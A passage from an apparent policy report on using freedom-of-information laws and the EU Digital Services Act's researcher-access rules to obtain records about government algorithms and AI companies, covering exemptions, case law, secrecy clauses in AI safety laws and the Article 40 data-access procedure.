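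This test would apply to a vendor's AI model, but Civio's victory does not guarantee the model's release. The ministry owned BOSCO and used it to run a public benefit. A company that sells its model to many agencies could argue more convincingly that publication would let competitors copy it. A Spanish court would then have to weigh the harm to the company against the model's effect on people's rights. It might order the agency to release the list of inputs, the test results and the documentation but let it withhold the parameters.

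BOSCO applies eligibility rules that programmers wrote, so its code contains the whole method. For a machine learning model, a Spanish requester would also have to obtain the trained parameters, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam.

British law is closer to the Spanish approach than to the American one. A public body that relies on section 43 must consider whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the commercial interest. If it claims commercial harm, it must also show that disclosure would be likely to cause that harm. A vendor's confidentiality clause is therefore not enough to justify withholding information under section 43, but a separate exemption covers information whose release would be a breach of confidence the vendor could sue over.

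### Law enforcement and security

DWP used the law enforcement exemption for its Advances model. The American counterpart, Exemption 7(E), protects techniques and guidelines and made up 23% of the exemptions cited in 2025. The usual argument for secrecy is that people would game a model if they knew how it worked.

The argument that disclosure would help people cheat the system is stronger for some requests than others. If a fraud model gives a lower risk score to any claim that includes a tenancy agreement, fraudsters who learn this will forge tenancy agreements. But claimants can't easily change their age or nationality, so confirming that the model uses them is less risky. It is even harder to see how anyone could exploit an overall error rate. Agencies should therefore apply the exemption to particular inputs and thresholds rather than to the whole system.

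The argument hardly applies to BOSCO, because the law sets out who qualifies for the discount. Reading the code would mainly show where the program departed from the law.

The Spanish government cited computer security as a reason not to release source code. It claimed in an official report that people who knew the code could attack its systems, mine cryptocurrencies and even reach the Tax Agency's data, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024). The lower court accepted this argument. There is some risk, since programmers sometimes leave passwords in their code, and a link to tax records would make a breach more serious. But officials can remove passwords before release and fix a weakness once they know about it. Many widely used security programs have public source code. Officials who list possible attacks in a report should also explain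 why those precautions would fail.

### Privacy and databases

Privacy is the most common reason for withholding records in both countries, and it is often a good one for AI systems. Removing names from a welfare model's training data may not be enough to protect people's privacy, because a combination of age, nationality, neighbourhood and household size can identify someone.

Researchers who check a model for bias need to link each person's characteristics to their score and the eventual decision. Agencies often keep these in separate tables, linked by a case number that counts as personal information. If officials black out the number, the researcher can't tell which entries in the three tables belong to the same person.

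In *Freedom of Information Laws and Access to Government Data*, the lawyer Jake Karr argues that FOI laws are flawed but can still force governments to reveal what data they collect and how they use it, including to train AI. One obstacle is that agencies don't have to create new records. An agency that stores everything in a database could treat almost any useful selection from it as a new record.

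Federal appeals courts have rejected the broadest version of that argument. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Justice* (2021), a newsroom wanted to know how many of the guns police traced each year had once belonged to law enforcement. The firearms bureau's tracing database held the data, but no document contained the totals. The court held that an agency does not create a new record by searching a database and extracting a subset of its data.

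In *ACLU Immigrants' Rights Project v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union wanted to follow individuals through arrest, detention and deportation. The immigration agency released spreadsheets on each stage but removed the identification numbers, so nobody could tell which entries concerned the same person. The court ruled that the agency had to replace each number with a meaningless code that stayed the same across the spreadsheets, and that doing so did not create a new record.

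That is almost exactly what a researcher needs to compare a model's scores with later decisions. The agency could keep the real case numbers, group ages into bands and leave out rare combinations of characteristics. Some risk of identifying people would remain, and there might be no safe version to release for a very small local scheme.

The two rulings probably do not let a requester make an agency run its model on invented test cases, because the scores would be new information rather than a selection from data the agency already had. To test the model this way, a requester needs a copy of it, as in Rotterdam, or the agency's cooperation.

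### Cost limits and late replies

British central departments can refuse a request on cost grounds if answering it would take more than 24 hours' work, the limit DSIT cited in refusing *New Scientist*. For most other public bodies the limit is 18 hours. In the first quarter of 2026, central bodies withheld information in full or in part in response to 7,657 requests, 2,196 of them on cost grounds. Refusals for cost and for vexatious or repeated requests together made up about half of all full refusals, and in those cases officials did not have to show that disclosure would harm anyone.

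The limit prevents one person from occupying an office for weeks, but it also makes it easier for departments with poor filing to refuse requests. A request for a department's model tests takes little work to answer if they are stored in one folder, but may exceed the limit if they are scattered across hundreds of staff mailboxes. Requesters can sometimes avoid this problem by asking for data instead of documents, because a programmer may be able to export a million scores faster than an official can read a thousand emails.

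That justification does not apply to late replies. American agencies took an average of 49 days to process simple requests in 2025, although the basic legal deadline is 20 working days. They took an average of 94 days to decide an appeal. Britain's central government bodies answered 89% of requests on time in early 2026. New Zealand's government agencies answered 98.4% on time in the first half of the year while handling a record 44,431 requests, according to the Public Service Commission (2026).

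The New Zealand figure suggests that governments can meet their deadlines if they organise themselves well, though some laws allow longer extensions than others. The figure is less informative about access, because a prompt refusal also counts as a reply on time. In AI cases, the long delays mostly come after the first reply. Lighthouse Reports took almost two years to gather what it needed to test Rotterdam's model, and Civio spent seven years obtaining its ruling.

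Some American agencies also reduce their backlogs by asking requesters whether they are "still interested". Massoglia reports that agencies often close the case just days later if they receive no answer. This can clear out abandoned requests, but it may also close requests from people who still want the records and have stopped checking for a reply that was months overdue.

### Requests written by AI

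Chatbots have made requests easier to send and sometimes harder to answer. British officials told the ICO that requests written with AI can be very long and repetitive, with unrelated comments and demands that belong elsewhere. Some cite decisions or court cases that do not exist. People also use AI to write their replies and complaints, which adds to the correspondence. MuckRock describes requesters pasting a legalistic refusal into a chatbot and sending the appeal it writes, whether or not the arguments are relevant. Officials then spend time checking false citations, the backlog grows, and more people turn to chatbots out of frustration.

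Freedom of information (FOI) requests to UK government departments rose by 21% in 2025, to 46,545. In *Asking for more*, Rosenbaum (2026) thinks AI is probably one cause, because when people ask a chatbot about a problem with the state, it may suggest an FOI request and offer to draft it. He also sees a benefit for people who did not know their rights or lacked the confidence to use them.

The evidence that AI is increasing the number of requests comes mostly from the impressions of the officials who receive them. Nobody has a reliable count of how many requests AI wrote, and the growth has not been steady. In the first quarter of 2026, departments received only about 2% more requests than a year earlier. In the US, more than half of the increase in 2025 came from the Department of Homeland Security, where a rise in immigration cases could easily have had more effect than chatbots.

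Under the ICO's guidance, using AI does not make a request invalid, and officials should ask for clarification or help the requester narrow a request that would exceed the cost limit. They may consider refusing a request as vexatious if, for example, the requester uses AI to send substantially the same request repeatedly, or a group uses it to send many related requests as part of a campaign. The last example could apply to researchers who coordinate their requests to a single agency. Chatbots also tend to draft requests for "all documents, communications and data" about a system, which makes even a serious request more likely to exceed the cost limit.

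### The agencies' defence

Officials have a reasonable case for caution, because an agency can release a withheld record later but can't take back one it has published. In the US, an official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority may be committing a crime. Workloads have also grown for reasons FOI officers don't control. American agencies had the equivalent of 4,823 full-time FOI staff in 2025, 14% fewer than the year before, while requests rose by 14%.

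These pressures explain much of the delay, but they do not show that the refusals are correct. UK central government bodies changed their decision at least partly in 28% of cases where people challenged a refusal through internal review. People are more likely to challenge a refusal that looks wrong, so the error rate for all refusals may be lower. It could also be higher, because the reviewers work for the same organisation that made the original decision and many people with a good case never ask for a review.

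Rosenbaum blames incentives for much of the problem. In some public bodies, FOI officers fear trouble if they release something sensitive but face little blame if a reviewer later overturns a refusal. When in doubt, they withhold the information, and more senior staff then have to spend time on the review. The Cabinet Office spent £15,000 on legal fees trying unsuccessfully to stop Rosenbaum from learning Boris Johnson's stated reasons for nominating people to the House of Lords.

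Agencies can also argue that disclosure would drive away vendors. A company might plausibly refuse to sell a model if every customer had to publish its parameters, but less plausibly if customers only had to publish a list of inputs or a bias test. Allegheny County obtained a model and explained how it worked, although academics built that model and had less reason than a commercial vendor to keep it secret.

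The British government has considered lowering the cost limit, according to a *Financial Times* report that Rosenbaum cites. A lower limit would reduce the work involved in some requests by letting public bodies refuse more requests without evidence that disclosure would cause harm. It would probably most affect requests for records scattered across several teams and suppliers, as records about AI systems often are.

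## Can freedom-of-information law reach AI companies?

In most countries, FOI law reaches AI companies only indirectly. Legislators wrote these laws to let people see how the state spends their taxes and uses its power over them, so the duty to answer requests falls on public bodies. A company is accountable instead to its owners, customers and regulators, and a general duty to open its files would help its competitors as much as researchers.

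Researchers can still get some of a lab's information from a government that holds it or a contractor that keeps records for a public body. Unlike most countries, South Africa also lets people request records from the company itself.

### Records that governments hold about labs

Governments learn about AI labs when the labs lobby ministers, sell software or let officials test a model. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, met Ireland's prime minister in May 2025, and the official note of the meeting was later released under FOI law. According to The Irish Times' *Fewer Irish people using ChatGPT than in other countries, OpenAI told Taoiseach* (2026), Friar said that 28% of people in Ireland used ChatGPT every week, compared with 50% in "the best countries". OpenAI did not name those countries when the newspaper asked. The figures may interest people studying chatbot adoption, but they came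 from a sales pitch and outsiders can't check them.

Journalists also requested records from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, which had met OpenAI on 7 April 2025, according to the public lobbying register. One request, in early September, was for the minutes and briefing notes. Another, six days later, was for all records of the meeting, including correspondence and presentations. The regulator granted both in part on 14 October, according to its *FOI Disclosure Log Q3 2025* (2025). The log does not include what the regulator released or its reasons for withholding the rest.

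A ruling on an older request to the same regulator better shows what such records contain. In November 2023 Ken Foxe of the transparency group Right to Know asked the regulator for its correspondence and meeting notes with social media companies about that month's riots in Dublin. The regulator withheld the notes in full, arguing that companies would be less frank in a crisis if their words might become public. The companies added that the notes contained trade secrets.

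Ireland's FOI appeals body, the Office of the Information Commissioner, rejected both arguments in *Mr. Ken Foxe / Right to Know & An Coimisiún na Meán* (June 2026). The investigator found that each note was eight to ten bullet points giving a high-level overview of a company's response, much of it already public, and that releasing the notes would neither deter cooperation nor help a competitor. The investigator did let the regulator, which had supplied more than 120 examples of abuse and threats against one of its members, withhold its staff's names and contact details.

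Foxe won two and a half years after asking, largely because the notes contained so little. The investigator accepted that a platform could be harmed if competitors learned enough to copy its moderation processes. Notes that described an AI model's safeguards in useful detail would probably stay secret for the same reason. The companies in Foxe's case had also supplied their information before the Digital Services Act took effect. OpenAI's meeting came afterwards, so it might be able to claim a legal duty of confidence that the others lacked.

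FOI requests cannot reach some regulators' files on the companies they oversee. Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces privacy law against the many technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin, but according to its *Freedom of Information Disclosure Log 2025* (2025), FOI law covers only the commission's general administration, such as staffing and accounts.

Elsewhere, requests have mostly turned up evidence of lobbying. *FOI/2025/194* (2025), a release by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, includes a lobbyist's emails arranging a meeting for OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Such records are useful for studying a company's influence on policy, but not for studying its models.

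The public institutes that test models probably hold the most valuable records. The U.S. AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute, since renamed CAISI, expanded its agreements with labs in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let officials evaluate models before and after release. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and Britain's AI Security Institute is part of DSIT, so FOI law covers both.

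A requester could ask CAISI for a copy of its agreement with a lab, the material the lab supplied, or CAISI's own test results. Exemption 4 would probably protect the lab's material as confidential business information, but not most of CAISI's own results. Officials might still classify those results, or withhold drafts and internal advice under an exemption for deliberations. In Britain, a lab could argue that disclosure would be a breach of confidence.

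Communications are an easier target than test results. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for the institute's messages to and from members of its research consortium that contained words such as "misinformation". Such a request could show what companies and officials discussed, but having to search for every member's messages gives an agency good reason to object to the workload.

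### Records that contractors hold

When a council subscribes to a chatbot, the vendor usually stores staff conversations on its own servers, but FOI law may still treat those conversations as the council's records. The Irish act covers records "held by, or under the control of" a public body. *ChatGPT and Freedom of Information*, a briefing by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, says government guidance applies the act to official records wherever staff keep them, including on private accounts and devices. British law also covers information that someone else holds on a public body's behalf.

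Whether freedom-of-information law reaches a company's records depends mainly on whether the company keeps them for the public body or for itself. Suppose a welfare agency hires a company to score benefit claims. The company holds the scores and case logs for the agency, but it holds the model's parameters and its development tests for its own business. The results of a bias test on the agency's claimants could belong in either group. If the contract requires the company to run the test and hand over the results on demand, the agency can hardly deny that it controls those results.

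American federal law is stricter. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records, because the funding agency had a right to obtain them but had never exercised that right. But in *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a contractor's survey data were agency records, because the department had ordered the work, relied on the data, planned to take possession of them and barred the contractor from releasing them without permission.

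Since 2007 the US statute has also covered records that a contractor maintains on an agency's behalf for records management. This clearly includes files that a company stores for an agency, but it applies less clearly to test results that a vendor keeps for itself while running a model. A federal agency might therefore be able to read a vendor's bias test on a video call, never take a copy, and truthfully tell a requester that it has no record.

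British ministers can close this gap by extending the FOI act to a particular company that provides a public body's service under contract, but they have rarely used their powers to extend the act. A public body can achieve much the same result by writing into the contract that it owns the logs and test results.

### South Africa's right to company records

South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to information held by another person, including a company, if they need it to exercise or protect a right. The Promotion of Access to Information Act (PAIA), available in full on the legal database SAFLII, puts this into effect. A requester must name the right and the record, and explain how the record would help. Courts ask whether the requester reasonably requires the record, meaning that it would bring a substantial advantage or meet some element of need. If so, the company can refuse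 only on a ground listed in the act.

The Campaign for Free Expression, a South African group, tried this before the general election of May 2024. It asked Meta, Google, X and TikTok what they were doing to prevent digital disruption of the vote. Meta received its request on 3 April and refused two weeks later because its legal residence was in the US, according to TechCentral. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that X also denied that South African law had jurisdiction over it. TikTok said that the act did not apply but gave general assurances anyway. Google sent an informal note with some information and offered to talk further. None supplied the requested documents.

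The Information Regulator, which handles complaints under the act, initially sided with the campaign. In August 2024 it rejected Meta's argument and found that, on the face of it, the group had a right to the information, according to Press Council of South Africa's *Investigation launched into Meta’s attempt to avoid South African law* (2024). A full investigation was to determine exactly what Meta had to provide. TechCentral reported that by September the regulator had accepted complaints against Meta, X and Google.

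The dispute then stalled over jurisdiction. In *SA’s information watchdog takes on ‘Big Tech’*, Mawson (2025) reported that Google and Meta were still refusing to release the records in November 2025, and attributed the case to a complaint by a group called Platform Transparency. The records included the companies' assessments of risks to the election and details of how they had applied their global policies in South Africa. The regulator's chair, Pansy Tlakula, was "of the firm view" that the act covers foreign companies doing business with South Africans, but had asked for a legal opinion.

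The Information Regulator's *Enforcement Notices* includes no order under the act against any of the four companies. Its latest entry dates from June 2026, more than two years after the election.

The act has more force against a company that accepts that the act covers it. In August 2023 a law centre at the University of the Witwatersrand asked the mining company Sibanye-Stillwater for its annual reports to the government on its social commitments near two platinum mines, such as housing. Sibanye refused, arguing that critics would quote one year's shortfall out of context and damage its reputation and share price.

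The Information Regulator's *Sibanye Stillwater Enforcement Notice* (2026) dismissed this as speculation and ordered the company to release the reports within ten days. The regulator put the burden of proof on Sibanye and found it strange that the company thought it could not respond to an unfair account of the reports.

The reasoning could help academics who study AI. The law centre relied partly on its constitutional right to freedom of scientific research, and the regulator accepted that information a university seeks for research is likely to be in the public interest. Researchers could make a similar case for access to a lab's tests of how safely its chatbot answers medical questions in isiZulu. But Sibanye had a legal duty to file its reports and to update local communities on the same projects. A lab would have a stronger argument for withholding tests it ran for its own purposes,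 especially if they contained trade secrets, which the act protects separately. The act overrides that protection only in narrow circumstances, such as an imminent and serious risk to public safety.

Even a clear win can take years. Moonstone's *Enforcement notice may signal tougher PAIA scrutiny for companies* dates the Sibanye notice to 22 May 2026, more than two and a half years after the request. If a company ignores such a notice, the regulator can't fine it and must lodge a criminal complaint against the company's information officer, according to *The regulator is watching* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Werksmans. A criminal complaint is a weak threat to an executive in California. The regulator wants Parliament to let it impose fines and release records itself if a company disobeys an order for 180 days.

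### Secrecy clauses in AI safety laws

New laws require labs to report more to governments, which would normally give requesters more records to ask for. But from the start, legislators have exempted many of these reports from FOI law.

Under California's SB 53, developers of the most powerful models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Section 22757.13(f), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts these reports and summaries from the California Public Records Act, along with reports from employees who raise safety concerns. From 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor an annual report on incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

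An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. Legislators moved them to a confidential filing to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

New York copied much of this approach in its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts incident reports and internal-use risk assessments from the state's FOI law, and the exemption still applies when the responsible office passes a report to another government body. The office's first annual report is due in 2028.

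Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep confidential the information they obtain under the act, and in particular to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and national security. Articles 53 and 55 apply the same rule to documents that developers of general-purpose models give the authorities.

A researcher can still use the EU's access-to-documents law to request the Commission's records. Margarida da Silva requested minutes and correspondence about a meeting with OpenAI, with partial success (da Silva, 2025, *Meeting with OpenAI 21 March 2024*). The law requires the Commission to release even commercially sensitive documents if there is an overriding public interest. But the EU's courts have let the Commission presume that whole files from merger and state-aid investigations are confidential, and it could well seek the same presumption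 for its files on AI models.

### Arguments for and against the secrecy

California's legislature justified its exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is convincing for a recent theft of a model's parameters, because the report might reveal the failed defence to other attackers before the lab could repair it. Secrecy also protects employees, since the details of a safety concern may identify the person who raised it even if they are not named.

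Supporters can also argue that secrecy makes companies more candid. The law can force a lab to report an incident, but SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" describing it. If the lab expects journalists to read the report, its lawyers have good reason to keep it short. The Irish regulator made a similar argument in Foxe's case and lost, but that case concerned bland meeting notes. Incident reports could contain much more that a company would hesitate to put in a public document.

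California's public records law already had exemptions for sensitive information, so officials could have withheld a dangerous passage without the new clause. Under the clause, they no longer have to explain what harm releasing a particular report would cause. It covers harmless reports as well as dangerous ones. It also has no end date, so a report on a weakness that a lab fixed in 2027 will still be exempt in 2035, when the information will be of little use to a thief.

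A blanket exemption therefore makes sense while a lab is still dealing with an incident, but it is hard to defend years later. Annual totals are a poor substitute for releasing the reports. If a few labs report three incidents between them, an anonymised summary may reveal almost nothing about what went wrong or whether officials responded well.

A New York bill covering company records in general would have made companies re-apply periodically to keep records they had submitted to state agencies exempt from disclosure (BillTrack50, 2025). It died in June 2026.

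SB 53 exempts the reports but not every record about them, so requesters in California can still ask how many reports the Office of Emergency Services received, how many arrived late, and what the office wrote to the companies, though the ordinary exemptions apply. The state may also send incident reports to the federal government. The federal FOI law would govern those copies, and the agency holding them would need an exemption under that law to withhold them.

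## How does the EU's right of researcher access to platform data work?

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies themselves to disclose data, so researchers don't depend on a government having a copy. The requirement applies only to very large services. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts their number at about 25, including social networks, shopping sites and porn sites, with ChatGPT newly added as a search engine.

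Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in full in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, gives researchers two rights. Article 40(12) lets them ask a company directly for data that is already public. Article 40(4) lets them ask a regulator to make the company provide data that is not public. In both cases, the research must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the EU. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). An Article 40(4) project may also assess how well a company's measures against these risks work.

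### Public data under Article 40(12)

A charity studying false claims about an election needs thousands of public posts in a form that software can analyse. Under Article 40(12), the charity can apply to the social network for them. It must be independent of commercial interests, disclose its funding, keep the data secure and show that it needs the data for its research. If it meets these conditions, the company must give it access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. The applicant doesn't have to be a university, and researchers don't have to be based in the EU, as Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* points out.

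The main weakness is that the company decides who qualifies to study it. A regulator cannot make the request on researchers' behalf, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide for applicants from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If the company refuses, the charity can complain to a regulator or the European Commission. But the Commission looks for signs of a systemic breach and does not give an opinion on individual cases, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. A complaint may therefore help later researchers more than it helps the charity.

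The Act also leaves "publicly accessible" undefined. In 2023 X temporarily showed posts only to people who had logged in, although anyone could open an account. If posts behind a login didn't count as publicly accessible, any company could end research by requiring one. In *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Daphne Keller argues for a broad definition, because researchers must separately show that their use of the data is necessary and proportionate. For example, a team studying healthcare fraud could collect posts from a Facebook group for cancer patients but discard anything that identifies the members.

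Her approach makes sense where anyone can get a login, but it is harder to apply to "private" Facebook groups, some of which have millions of members. Members may not have expected researchers to copy their posts, and Keller accepts that a court might exclude such groups altogether. Companies have less room to argue about their terms of service. In its decision against X, the Commission established that a platform cannot use its contract to ban scraping (the automated copying of web pages) or set prices that restrict research, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*.

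### An application for non-public data

Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university suspects that a video app recommends more and more dieting videos to teenagers who have watched a few. The app has a safety feature meant to prevent this. She and two colleagues want six months of recommendations shown to a random sample of teenage accounts, and the time each user spent on each video. They also want the results of the company's A/B tests of the feature, in which some users had it and others did not. The company has its EU headquarters in Dublin.

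None of this is public, so the team needs Article 40(4). The Act sets out the main steps. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a set of detailed rules usually called the delegated act, adds most of the deadlines.

| Step | Time limit | Who decides | Who must prove or do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application through the EU portal | None | Nobody yet | Researchers must show that they meet every condition |
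| Initial assessment | None of its own | Dutch regulator, but only as an opinion | Same |
| Vetting and reasoned request | 80 working days from the application; the regulator can extend this if it gives reasons | Irish regulator | Same |
| Request for amendment | 15 days for the company to ask, 15 for the regulator to decide | Irish regulator | Company must justify its objection and offer an alternative |
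| Mediation | 5 working days to ask, 20 to begin, at most 40 to finish | The parties, if they agree; otherwise the regulator's decision stands | Company must identify what it objects to, and pays |
| Delivery | Date set in the reasoned request | Irish regulator sets the terms | Company must provide the data |
| Publication of results | A reasonable period after the research ends | Researchers | Researchers must publish free of charge |

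The psychologist could apply directly to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, but it encourages EU researchers to apply through their own country's regulator because it expects many applications. Either way, she should write in English, since Coimisiún na Meán assesses documents only in English or Irish, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. If she applies through the Dutch regulator, it forwards her application with its opinion, and Coimisiún na Meán makes the final decision. The 80 days start when she applies, so any time the Dutch regulator takes reduces the time Coimisiún na Meán has to decide.

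A research team must meet seven conditions. Each member must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. The application must disclose who is paying for the research, explain how the team will keep the data secure, and show that the team needs the data it requests for the period it requests. The project must serve the purposes set out in the Digital Services Act, and the team must commit to making its results available to the public for free.

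Some of these conditions are easy to prove. An employment contract shows affiliation, and a letter from the university can confirm that it has secure computers. Independence may be harder to prove. The European Commission suggests a declaration as one form of proof, but Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, warns that merely disclosing a commercial interest does not meet the condition. It can also demand further information under section 187 of the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), as amended in 2024. Because the burden of proof is on the researchers, a good project can fail if its application has too little evidence. One team that applied on the day the portal opened failed on five of the seven conditions, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

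If the psychologist's application succeeds, the Irish regulator sends the company a reasoned request that sets when access must start and end and the terms on which she will see the data. The regulator also publishes an overview of the request on the portal. Later applicants can learn from these overviews what kind of request succeeded, but not why others failed, because the portal does not include rejected applications.

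### Objections by the company

The company can ask the regulator to amend the request only if it does not have access to the data, or if giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or different data that would serve the purpose.

In the psychologist's case, the company might reply that it deletes recommendation logs after 30 days. The regulator would check whether the company had given evidence for this and whether the problem was permanent. If the company claimed that the A/B tests contained trade secrets, the regulator would have to consider how likely and how severe the harm was, and how much the security terms already reduced it. Commercial concerns can justify stricter terms, but the European Commission says they don't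 automatically justify a refusal.

The EU's right of access gives trade secrets less protection than American FOI law has given them since the *Argus Leader* ruling. The difference is reasonable, because an FOI release may reach every competitor, whereas the platform's data would go to three identified people who must keep it secure.

The regulator must tell the psychologist about the objection and may ask her for information, but she has no right to respond to the objection. If the company dislikes the decision, it can request mediation, and the regulator may invite her to join. The regulator can decline to take part, and no outcome of the mediation binds it.

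If the company raises no objection, the team waits up to 16 weeks for the reasoned request, four times as long as the basic deadline for a US agency to answer an FOI request. An objection adds about a month. Mediation can add another 13 weeks, bringing the total to almost eight months, not counting public holidays, an extension or a court case. The team then waits until the delivery date in the request.

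If a company still refuses, the Irish regulator, which knows the case best, would depend on the Commission to make the company comply. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, explain that only the Commission enforces the special duties of very large services.

Once the team has the data, it can't easily change its plans. The company can ask for an amendment, but the researchers have no equivalent procedure. Coimisiún na Meán requires a new application if a doctoral student joins the project, the team needs more time, or the team wants to reuse the data for another study. The team also isn't allowed to show the data to peer reviewers. Anyone who wants to check its findings against the original records has to apply separately, and may wait another 16 weeks for a decision.

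The regulator can end access early if it finds that a researcher no longer meets the conditions. It may start an investigation based on information from a third party, which could be the company, but it must let the researcher respond before ending access.

### Data catalogues, secure access and contract terms

The psychologist has to specify the data she needs, but only the company knows what it records. To reduce this problem, the delegated act requires each company to publish a catalogue of its data, with the structure of each dataset and suggested terms of access. The Commission adopted the act in July 2025, and it took effect that October. Article 6 imposes much the same duty as the data inventory in the draft, although Botero Arcila and colleagues write that the final version dropped the inventory.

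A catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers may ask for data that it leaves out. How useful it is depends on the company. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) compared the catalogues that companies published from November 2025. Meta and Google linked to existing datasets and tools, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu provided tables of mostly numerical measures. Zalando, an online clothes shop, offered the widest range, including documents about content moderation and A/B tests, which social networks could presumably list too.

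Even a good catalogue may not help researchers who don't yet know what to look for. A request for videos tagged "diet" would miss any that used slang to avoid the app's filters. Botero Arcila and colleagues therefore want regulators to accept requests for system-level data, which describes how a whole platform behaved over a period. Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) also criticises requiring people to make very specific requests when they can see so little of the systems.

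The objection to broad requests is that they may include data on millions of people with no connection to the research question. Aggregated figures would be less intrusive, but the psychologist needs to follow individual accounts to see whether their recommendations changed. A regulator could let her explore a small sample first and then apply for the rest, but under the current rules that would take two applications.

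The Irish regulator decides how the researcher receives the data. It can order the company to send her files over a secure connection, or to put the data in a secure research environment, where she can analyse it but not remove it. The operator of that environment must give each researcher an individual login, provide enough computing power for the project and keep logs that allow an audit of everything done there.

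The company may operate the environment. This keeps sensitive data off a university's computers, but the company could learn from the logs what its critics are investigating before they publish. The European Commission's rules allow an outside operator, which would avoid this problem, but do not require the regulator to prefer one.

The rules also limit the contract terms that the company can ask researchers to accept. The company may not dictate how they store or delete the data, or stop them from using standard analytical software, if this could hinder the research and the reasoned request does not provide for it. It also may not add its own conditions on the use of personal data. It must supply the codebooks and other documents researchers need to understand the data.

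Non-disclosure agreements are still possible, because the regulator can consider them when it sets the terms of access. The delegated act does not mention clauses letting a company review a paper before publication. Such a clause would fit badly with the researchers' commitment to publish, but it would be up to the regulator to exclude it.

### What "data" means

Neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", and companies have argued for narrow definitions. Annabell examined ten submissions on the draft delegated act, covering 15 very large services. Booking.com and Amazon wanted to limit the term to raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving researchers raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building new logging tools.

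Under Amazon's reading, the psychologist could get viewing times but not a memo explaining why staff changed the safety feature. Annabell warns that such definitions suit computer scientists and could exclude humanities and social science research that relies on other kinds of evidence. If X's view prevailed, the psychologist might receive only averages, which would not show whether the same teenagers saw more dieting videos each week.

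Meta's argument is stronger because the delegated act allows for the possibility that data does not exist, and a new logging system could be expensive to build. But the argument should not cover making a new selection from data the company already has. American courts have made a similar distinction in freedom of information cases. A company that chooses what to log still has some control over what outsiders can study.

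The official texts support a broad reading of "data". The European Commission's examples include the content that individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, the results of A/B tests, and records of changes to moderation systems. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, states in its guide that it accepts applications for "any type of data" that meet the conditions. However, the Commission's examples are in the delegated act's preamble, and the Irish guide is not legally binding.

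Researchers have a clear claim to records of use, a good claim to test results, and a weaker claim to a system's internals. Article 40(3) lets regulators demand an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of a company's algorithms, while Article 40(4) gives researchers only "access to data". A company could argue that lawmakers deliberately kept code and trained parameters from researchers. A researcher could reply by citing the Commission's examples, which include data on algorithmic moderation systems and processes. Neither provision expressly gives researchers the right to run their own tests on a system.

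### Data-protection duties

The psychologist's request concerns children, and their viewing habits might suggest that some have an eating disorder. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone who handles personal data needs a legal basis, and a further justification for health data.

The European Commission treats Article 40(4) as a legal obligation on the company, which gives the company a legal basis for handing over the data. The researchers need a separate legal basis, which can be a task in the public interest or their legitimate interests. For sensitive data such as health information, they must also qualify for an exception for substantial public interest or scientific research.

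Researchers have to show that they have assessed the risks to the people in the data, for example through a data protection impact assessment. Coimisiún na Meán calls this assessment good practice even when it is unclear whether the GDPR requires one. The regulator can consult a privacy authority before approving the request.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, has yet to give more detailed advice. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted in September, cover subjects such as advertising and the protection of minors but have no section on Article 40. Respondents to the consultation noticed the omission, and the Board promised to deal with Article 40 separately, according to its report on the responses (EDPB (2026)).

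The guidelines do confirm that the two laws have equal rank, so a company can't simply argue that privacy law overrides the duty to give access. Users' privacy is also not one of the two listed grounds for amending a reasoned request, though a company might try to argue that it counts as "confidential information". The regulator should already have dealt with privacy when it vetted the researchers and set their terms. But without common guidance, regulators have to decide for themselves how much detail about individual teenagers a study like the psychologist's can justify.

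### Limits on purpose and eligibility

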